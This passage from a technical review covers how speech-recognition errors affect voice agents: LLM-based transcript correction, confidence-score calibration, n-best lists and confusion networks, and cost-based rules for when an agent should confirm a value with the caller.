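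WavLM and XLS-R, the recognizers with the largest gains, are both CTC systems that spell out words without a language model of their own. The corrector fixed many of WavLM's spelling mistakes. Whisper's decoder already contains a language model. After Xu and colleagues trained it on similar conversations, Llama's knowledge of language added nothing, and Llama couldn't use the audio as Whisper's decoder could. Whisper's error rate was still 32%, so a high error rate alone doesn't mean that a language model will help.

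Giving Llama the three previous utterances raised the WER for the trained Whisper from 32.9% to 37.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that errors in the earlier transcripts spread to the later ones.

Even a successful corrector adds errors. On the unpublished Frisian sentences, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,129 errors and introduced 222, about one for every five it fixed. It improved 54.9% of these sentences and made 7.5% worse. On the public sentences, it introduced about one error for every four it fixed. These counts don't separate numbers or negations from other words, so they don't show how often a corrector changes a dose or a "not".

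### Letting the model choose only from known names

A language model corrects names better when it has a list to choose from. *RECOVER*, which matches names in a transcript to known phrases, lets the model replace words only with a phrase from the list. The spelling must be reasonably similar, and a second check can reject the change. On earnings calls transcribed by Whisper large-v3, the error rate on words in names fell from 15.9% to 9.8% with GPT-4o, while overall WER stayed at about 12.4%.

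In tests with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, much of this gain depended on the list. Without a list, ordinary correction removed 11% to 13% of the name errors and raised overall WER. When asked to use the list, with no other restrictions, the model removed 33%, slightly more than *RECOVER*'s 28%. But it also changed 5.9% of the words in the transcripts, compared with *RECOVER*'s 0.2%, and deleted far more of what people had said.

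Correction also depends on how many of the names are on the list. When the list held only a quarter of them, *RECOVER* removed 8% of the name errors instead of 28%. The rules allow the model to replace a correct but unlisted name with a similar one from the list, so a missing name could cause a new error, although *RECOVER* argues that it is only a missed correction. With GPT-4o, precision fell from 92.7% to 89.8%, so the method does introduce some wrong names.

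The best source for a correction is another record of the same event. In *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (Timmel, Vogel and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o corrected transcripts of debates in the Bern cantonal parliament using the official minutes. In a sample checked by hand, the number of correct names and similar items rose from 52 of 72 to all 72. WER fell from 15.7% to 11.1%, though more thorough Whisper settings contributed. The newer GPT-4.1 fixed fewer errors and sometimes added new ones by changing verb endings. Unlike a list of names, minutes can also confirm amounts and votes, but they exist only after the debate. An agent on a live call has no such record of what the caller is saying.

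## Can an agent be told how sure the recognizer was, and when should it ask?

Along with its top transcript, a recognizer can send an agent a confidence score for each word or a list of runner-up transcripts, which the agent can use to decide whether to act or check with the caller. But the scores are a weak guide. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognizers and found that low scores caught between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, and that about half of the words with low scores were right. When a mistake would have serious consequences, it is usually better for the agent to ask even if the score is high.

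### One order in four forms

Suppose a customer phones a warehouse and says "order fifteen crates" over a noisy line. The recognizer gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.60 and "fifty" 0.40. The table shows, with invented numbers, what the recognizer could pass on to the agent.

| Form | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Top transcript | order fifteen crates |
| Word confidence scores | order (1.00) fifteen (0.60) crates (0.97) |
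| N-best list | order fifteen crates (0.58); order fifty crates (0.39); order fifteen grates (0.02); order fifty grates (0.01) |
| Confusion network | order; fifteen (0.60) or fifty (0.40); crates (0.97) or grates (0.03) |

The top transcript doesn't show how sure the recognizer was. Word scores mark "fifteen" as doubtful but don't give the alternative, so the agent can ask "How many?" but not "Fifteen or fifty?" An n-best list of whole transcripts also includes "fifty". But a longer sentence with five doubtful words and two options for each has 32 possible versions, and the top five may all contain "fifteen". A confusion network lists the options at each position, so it covers all 32 with five pairs of words.

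Some recognizers also produce a word lattice, a graph in which every path is a candidate sentence and every link has a score. A lattice holds the most information but doesn't fit easily into a language model's prompt. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (2023), Dighe, Su and colleagues found that a lattice written out as text often exceeded their model's 2,048-token limit, so they used n-best lists. Confusion networks are much smaller than lattices, with similar or better accuracy, according to *Joint Contextual Modeling for ASR Correction and Language Understanding* (2020).

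A confusion network can also include an empty option, for the chance that there was no word at that position. Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, wrote confusion networks as text for language models, with a vertical bar between the options, and had to omit the empty option. An agent reading this format can learn that "fifteen" might be "fifty", but not that the recognizer was unsure whether "not" was said at all.

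### Where a confidence score comes from

At each step, the decoder gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score sᵥ. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y) = exp(s_y) / ∑ᵥ exp(sᵥ)

A token's confidence is the probability the recognizer gave it. For a word made of several tokens, *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) averages the token confidences. This average can hide a low-confidence token. If the recognizer splits "Daalhuis" into three tokens with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the word gets 0.75, although one piece of the name is probably wrong.

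Recognizers' confidence scores are often too high. Jia and Van hamme attribute this to the overconfidence typical of neural networks and to biases from the language model and the search for the best sentence. The nurse who said "Lamictal" is an example of the language model's effect. The recognizer favored "Lamisil" by almost seven to one, a confidence of 0.87, mainly because "Lamisil" was more common in its training data. That score might be right for the general public, but it would be far too high in an epilepsy clinic.

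Confidence scores can also be too low. A recognizer that extends several candidate sentences in parallel chooses the one with the best total score, which may contain a token that ranked second or third at its own step. A second-ranked token's confidence can't exceed 0.5, and a third-ranked token's can't exceed one third, because every higher-ranked token has at least as much. Many of these tokens are still right, because the rest of the sentence supports them.

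A dropped word gets no confidence score because it isn't in the transcript. Jia and Van hamme therefore leave deletions out of their tests, as do Kuhn and colleagues. If a recognizer drops "not" from "do not give more than fifteen milligrams", every remaining word may have a high score.

### Measuring and improving calibration

A recognizer is well calibrated if the words it scores at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from this. The evaluator sorts the N scored words or tokens into groups Bₘ with similar confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

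ECE = ∑ₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose 900 words have an average confidence of 0.98 and 97% of them are right, while another 100 have an average confidence of 0.80 and only half are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039, even though the scores are off by 0.30 on the 100 doubtful words, where the agent needs them most. Maximum calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst group, here 0.30, instead of the average across groups.

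Jia and Van hamme found this pattern in a recognizer trained and tested on audiobooks. Its token confidence had an ECE of 1.75% and a maximum error of 20.04%. They trained a very small network, with about 600 parameters, to predict whether each token was right from its score, its rank, the scores of the other tokens in the sentence and the top four candidates at that step. This lowered the ECE to 0.30% and the maximum error to 4.50%. For whole words, the maximum error fell from 17.91% to 8.17%. The method needs details of the recognizer's search, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text and word scores.

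Temperature scaling is a simpler correction. It divides the raw scores by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax step. If two options have raw scores 2 apart, the higher-scoring one gets a confidence of 0.88 without scaling and 0.73 with T = 2. The order of the options stays the same, so the transcript doesn't change.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested Whisper on 400 sentences mixed with speech-like noise that was three to sixty times as powerful as the voice. They found that 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. They then trained a classifier to find overconfident tokens and applied temperature scaling only to those, which lowered the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident errors to 6.6%.

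Better calibration did little to separate right tokens from wrong ones. Before scaling, a threshold that accepted 28.8% of the wrong tokens rejected 28.8% of the right ones. After scaling, both rates were 27.8%. Scaling gives the better-calibrated probabilities that the asking rule needs, but an agent would still question many correct words and accept many wrong ones. Huo and colleagues removed obviously invented text beforehand, so their results don't show whether Whisper's scores can help detect it.

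Another approach is to train the recognizer itself to estimate confidence. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper to produce a confidence score for each word from a recording and a transcript. The smallest version did better than a standard confidence network on eight data sets unlike its training data, and the largest did better still. This method uses the audio, unlike a correction based only on the transcript's scores.

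Confidence scores from different products aren't comparable. In the test by Kuhn and colleagues, which used 90 English recordings, Google's recognizer had an average confidence of 0.94 and a WER of 24%, while IBM's had an average confidence of 0.87 and a WER of 15%. The threshold that best separated right words from wrong ones ranged from 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google. The researchers used the correct version of each transcript to choose its best threshold, so a developer who has to set one in advance would probably catch fewer errors or raise more false alarms.

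People didn't benefit from confidence scores either. Kuhn and colleagues had 36 German speakers correct Whisper transcripts while the recording played once. Participants were more likely to change an error if it was underlined, but they removed about the same share of errors overall. They removed 47% with no highlighting, 48% when the editing software underlined doubtful words, and 45% when it underlined more words.

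### Do alternatives help a language model?

Dighe and colleagues at Apple tested whether a 7-billion-parameter language model could tell if a person was speaking to a voice assistant or to someone else. They gave it either the recognizer's top transcript or a list of likely transcripts (an n-best list), each with a score that was lower for more likely transcripts. Without training on this task, the model did worse with the list. It mistook 43.0% of the remarks meant for other people for speech to the assistant when given eight transcripts, compared with 30.0% when given only the top one.

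In one case the model's explanation treated a cost of −144.2 as a sign that the recognizer was not very confident, although this was the lowest cost on the list and so marked the most likely transcript. After fine-tuning on about 200,000 examples, the model wrongly accepted 8.3% of inputs that were not real requests when given only the top transcript and 4.7% when given eight, while still accepting about 90% of real requests. Leaving the costs out of training raised the 4.7% only to 4.9%, so the alternative transcripts seem to have helped much more than their costs.

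A later study, *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024), reports gains of roughly 20% to 40% from giving a model both the n-best lists and the previous request, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the lists.

Everson and colleagues, at Amazon, gave language models a correct passage and a spoken question about it. The models received the question as either the top transcript or a confusion network. For the question "how many total yards did denver gain", the network had five options for "total", including "towel" and "two". The researchers dropped options with a probability below 0.3, which left only "total". The table shows the share of 4,800 questions that each model answered exactly right. "One example" means that the prompt included a sample question and answer.

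| Language model | Top transcript | Confusion network | Correct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one example | 43.0% | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5, no example | 36.5% | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| BLOOMZ-3B, one example | 27.1% | 24.3% | 36.7% |

Only GPT-3.5 with an example improved, by 1.7 points. Extra options can also lead a model to replace a word that was already right. For the question "what do these teachers not do?", the top transcript was correct, but the network also listed "knocked" and "knock" as alternatives to "not", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock". When more than about 70% of the words were wrong, the top transcript worked better because most of the network's options were wrong too.

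These language models are old. In newer work on correcting transcripts, GPT-5.1 used five guesses per sentence to remove about a third of the errors in West Frisian. A list helps only if it contains the right word, and Bao's searches with up to five transcripts of each question recovered little because Whisper made the same mistake in all of them. No published test seems to have given any of 2026's leading language models n-best lists or confidence scores and then measured its tool calls.

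### Correcting only the doubtful transcripts

A developer could also use the scores to avoid sending a language model transcripts that are probably right. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems* (Naderi, Hermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on English audiobooks. An add-on program averaged Whisper's token probabilities into word scores. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 corrected a sentence only if its lowest word score was below 0.7.

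| Recognizer | Recordings | Sentences sent for correction | WER before | WER, GPT-3.5 | WER, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | Clean | 86.6% | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% |
| Whisper Medium | Clean | 64.3% | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% |
| Whisper Large V3 | Clean | 53.0% | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% |
| Whisper Tiny | Harder | 94.0% | 17.45% | 15.49% | 13.65% |
| Whisper Medium | Harder | 72.8% | 8.20% | 6.67% | 6.97% |
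| Whisper Large V3 | Harder | 60.4% | 4.82% | 4.91% | 4.93% |

Correction helped the two weaker recognizers and slightly harmed the strongest, even with the filter. Large V3 got fewer than 3% of words wrong on the clean recordings, yet more than half of its sentences had a word below the threshold. The filter therefore sent the language model many sentences that were already right.

The study gives little evidence that filtering helped. For Whisper Tiny, the best threshold on the sentence's average score was 0.95, which sent nearly every sentence for correction. Naderi and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3.5 a list of the low-confidence words and letting it change only those. The best WER with this restriction was 7.55%, compared with 6.65% when GPT-3.5 could change any word in any sentence. This is consistent with low scores missing about half of the errors. The results may also overstate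 how well the language models correct errors, because their training data could have included the audiobooks' text.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions on recorded conversations, calls the benefit of rescoring n-best lists with large language models debatable when the recognizer is already good. Rescoring is also slow, because the language model must score every candidate. In *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026), Li, Shinozaki and Kawahara computed a language model's word probabilities in advance and looked them up during recognition. This improved on the recognizer's first result in 28 of 39 settings.

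*Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the language model more weight relative to the sound when the recognizer is less sure of a token. This suits words that the context makes obvious, but it seems risky for numbers, because the context rarely favors "fifteen" over "fifty".

### When asking is worth it

The agent can compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of a question. Let p be the probability that the value it has is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong value, and c the cost of asking, mostly the caller's time and patience. If the answer to the question settles the matter, the agent should ask when

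(1 − p) L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

Suppose that shipping the wrong number of crates costs the warehouse $35 and a question costs $2. The agent should then act without asking only if the recognizer's confidence is above 1 − 2/35 = 0.943. For "fifteen" at 0.60, the expected loss from acting is 0.40 × 35 = $14, so the agent should ask. If a mistake cost only $3, the threshold would be 0.33 and the agent should go ahead. L also depends on which word is in doubt, since errors in negations and numbers broke the most tool calls in the edits by Wang and colleagues.

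The rule fails if the score overstates the recognizer's accuracy. Suppose the recognizer reports 0.96 for amounts it gets right only 80% of the time. The expected loss under the rule is 0.04 × $35 = $1.40, so the agent acts without asking, but the true expected loss is 0.20 × $35 = $7. Over 100 such orders, the 20 wrong shipments cost $700, while asking every time would have cost $200.

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a similar rule for voice agents. They count both the benefit G of a right action and the cost C of a wrong one, so L = G + C. With G = 1 and a cost of 0.3 for asking, an action that is easy to undo (C = 1) needs a probability of being right of at least 0.85, and one that is hard to undo (C = 10) needs 0.97. If one question in five fails, for instance because the caller answers vaguely or hangs up, and the agent then does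 nothing, their formula gives lower thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95.

Latif and colleagues point out that p also depends on whether the person was speaking to the agent and whether the agent should follow that person's requests. For example, a television advertisement that says "order more milk" can be transcribed perfectly and still lead to a wrong order. If the agent is 95% sure of each of these and of the words, and the three are independent, p is 0.95³, or about 0.86, which is below the warehouse's threshold.

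Several decision rules were tested in a simulation of 200,000 requests, 40% of which were costly to get wrong. In one condition, the recognizer's confidence was inflated by raising it to the power of 0.4, which turns 0.60 into 0.82 and 0.87 into 0.95. At the warehouse, an agent given these inflated scores would act on values that are right 87% of the time, even though the expected loss from acting on them is more than twice the cost of asking. With the inflated scores, rules that used the same threshold for every action got about 7% of the costly actions wrong, while tuned or calibrated rules that took the cost of the action into account got at most 0.3% wrong.

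Those rules performed well mainly because they almost always asked before a high-stakes action, so the inflated score had little influence. The best policy in the basic simulation was to confirm every high-stakes action. It asked in 66% of cases, which would annoy many callers, and it lost its advantage when high-stakes requests were rarer or questions carried a larger penalty.

In tests by Latif and colleagues on real recordings from smart glasses, an agent built on the audio model Qwen2-Audio acted on 41.2% of remarks that were not meant for it. Adding a tuned decision rule between the model and its tools reduced this to 7.9%. A rule that used only the recognizer's confidence reduced it only to 36.5%, because the words of these remarks were often clear. With the rules they tested, the agent asked a question in about a quarter of valid requests, and it interrupted people in more than a third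 of the cases where they weren't talking to it. The recordings contain no answers to these questions, so the researchers had to assume how often asking would work.

Telling the model in its prompt to stay silent unless addressed was less effective. Even with the best prompt, it acted on 19.4% of the stray remarks. Agents that work with text also act when they should not. In a test that Latif and colleagues cite, each task has a near-identical version that the agent should not carry out, and the best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. These results favor having separate software decide whether to act, rather than giving a language model a score and letting it choose.

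Such software still needs a trustworthy probability. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), this is hard to get when a model uses tools, because its confidence that it should call a tool can be too high while its confidence in the final answer is too low, or the reverse. A second recognizer offers one check, since a number the two systems disagree about is doubtful whatever their scores. Latif and colleagues found that weighting three simulated tools by their confidence and by how well each suits the conditions raised the share of correct content from 83.5% to 88.9%. The gain was only about two percentage points when the estimate of the conditions ignored overlapping speech.

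An agent can sometimes wait instead of asking. In the simulation, when speakers corrected themselves during a high-stakes request, agents that acted immediately used the abandoned value in 38.6% of cases. Agents that waited for the end of the sentence before a high-stakes action used it in 2.4%, and the average delay rose by 0.44 seconds. In the Spanish freight calls, waiting would help with corrected prices only if the recognizer also transcribed the correction, which the two cascades often didn't.

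### Confirmation in earlier dialogue systems

Designers of telephone systems faced the same decision long before large language models, and they distinguished two ways to confirm a value. In explicit confirmation the system asks, "You want fifteen crates, is that right?" In implicit confirmation it puts the value into the next question, "When should the fifteen crates arrive?", and the caller can answer or object. Implicit confirmation avoids the extra turn that an explicit question takes, but a caller may not notice a wrong number or may not know how to interrupt.

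Early systems often used fixed confidence thresholds, accepting results with high scores, confirming those with middling scores and rejecting those with low scores. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) replaced hand-picked thresholds with ones based on factors such as the time a question takes and the consequences of failing the task, estimated from dialogue data. The asking rule above is a simplified version of that idea.

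A caller's reply to a confirmation question is also evidence of whether the system has the right value. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) trained a model to update the system's confidence in a value after such a reply. The model was significantly more accurate than the rules of thumb that most systems used. Their next model, in *A K Hypotheses + Other Belief Updating Model* (2006), kept several candidate values for each item instead of one. Bohus's *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces* reports a study with real users of a working system, in which this kind of updating made conversations more successful and efficient across a wide range of recognition error rates.

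The most general version treats the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. The caller's goal is the hidden part. The system keeps a probability for every possible goal, called its belief, and updates it after each reply:

new belief in v ∝ P(reply | v) × old belief in v

It then chooses the action with the best expected outcome over the whole conversation, whether that is a question or a booking. Williams (2010) explains in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that this design is needed because recognition errors are common and impossible to detect reliably, so a system can never know the state of a conversation for certain. The drawback is that exact solutions are computationally intractable, so working systems have to approximate, as the review *POMDP-based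 Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) explains.

The updating formula shows why the wording of a question matters. Suppose the agent repeats "How many crates?" and the recognizer again returns "fifteen", with the same 60:40 chance of confusion. The belief in "fifteen" rises only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The recognizer would have to return "fifteen" seven times in a row to pass 0.943, and if it always makes the same mistake, the repeats add no evidence. A yes-or-no question works much better because "yes" and "no" sound different. If the recognizer gets those right 95% of the time and callers answer correctly, one "yes" to "Did you say fifteen?" raises the belief to 0.97.

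Latif and colleagues argue that current voice agents have largely given up this approach and keep no probabilities for the other values the caller might have meant. A developer could restore part of it without a full POMDP by keeping the two most likely values for each argument and updating their probabilities after every reply.

### Callers who confirm a wrong value

A caller can say yes to the wrong number. They may not be listening, or they may hear "fifty" as "fifteen" over the same bad line. If one in five callers said yes when the number was wrong, a "yes" in the example above would raise the belief only to 0.86, and the warehouse's agent should still not act.

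The asking rule can take this into account. If a question catches a share k of the wrong values, asking is worth it when

(1 − p) k L > c

*τ-Elicitation*, the test in which agents phoned simulated people to collect names and addresses, gives a rough estimate of k. When agents checked a value they had misheard, they ended up with the right one 24% to 37% of the time. With k at 0.3, the warehouse's threshold falls from 0.943 to 0.81. The agent should still ask about "fifteen", but asking removes only $4.20 of the $14 expected loss. For an expensive order, it would do better to use another channel as well, such as a text message containing the number.

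A cheap question can be worth asking even if it catches fewer errors. An implicit confirmation that costs $0.50 and catches half the wrong values is worth using whenever p is below 0.97. At p = 0.95, the agent should therefore mention the fifteen crates in its next question, although an explicit confirmation that cost $2 and caught every error would not be worth using.

Spelling out a value makes it easier to recognize, since "one five" and "five zero" are easier to tell apart than "fifteen" and "fifty". A caller can also compare a read-back digit by digit. But the agents in τ-Voice still got spelled names and email addresses wrong. Read-back also takes time. At the podcasts' rate of about 10,000 words an hour, ten digits take less than four seconds, plus the caller's answer. That is short for a single phone number, but reading back five values in one call would be tedious.

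Bogavelli and colleagues set a sensible standard in EVA's grading instructions. They expect an agent to clarify doubtful names, codes and values before making a change that can't be undone, but to ask about a simple lookup only if the lookup fails.

The evidence that read-back works in practice is thin. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a company whose agents get spoken confirmation before they change addresses or issue refunds, but this is the vendor's own account. No published experiment seems to have planted wrong values in a current agent's read-backs to real callers and counted how many callers accepted them. None seems to have measured how much time read-back adds per error caught, either. Without such measurements, a developer has to guess k, and the guess matters as much as the confidence score.

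### Uncertainty in records and training data

The question comes up again when another program uses a stored value. The warehouse's database could store 15 together with its probability of 0.60, the alternative 50, the recognizer's name and version, and whether the caller confirmed the number. A program that counts the week's orders could use the 15 as it is, because L is small. A program that charges the customer's card has a larger L and could hold the order until someone checks it. If the database stores only "15", neither program has any information that the number is uncertain.

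The recognizer's version matters because scores differ so much between products. Fields scored 0.90 by two different recognizers, or by two versions of the same one, may be right at very different rates. Stored scores would also leave many errors unmarked. In a transcript with 80 wrong words, not counting dropped ones, the database would flag about 90 words at the rates Kuhn and colleagues found for Whisper. Of those, 43 would be wrong and 47 right, leaving 37 errors unflagged. If the company keeps the original audio, a link to it would let a person settle the doubtful cases.

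Developers can also use confidence to choose training data, by dropping pseudo-labels with low scores. This filter should remove much garbled text, but it can't detect missing words, because they have no scores. The Flemish recognizer that got worse by training on its own transcripts failed mostly by leaving out speech. The filter would probably also remove many rare names, which are often the words a developer most wants the next recognizer to learn.

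Weighting each mention of a name by its confidence score, instead of dropping any, would keep the rare names but not fix a consistent error. In the earlier example, the transcripts had the wrong name, "Anika Dalhouse", ten times and the seismologist's real name, Ineke Daalhuis, twice. If each wrong mention scored 0.4 and each right one 0.7, weighting would reduce the wrong name's share from 83% to 74%, and a model would still learn the wrong name. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model learns fewer false names when its training transcripts include confidence scores.
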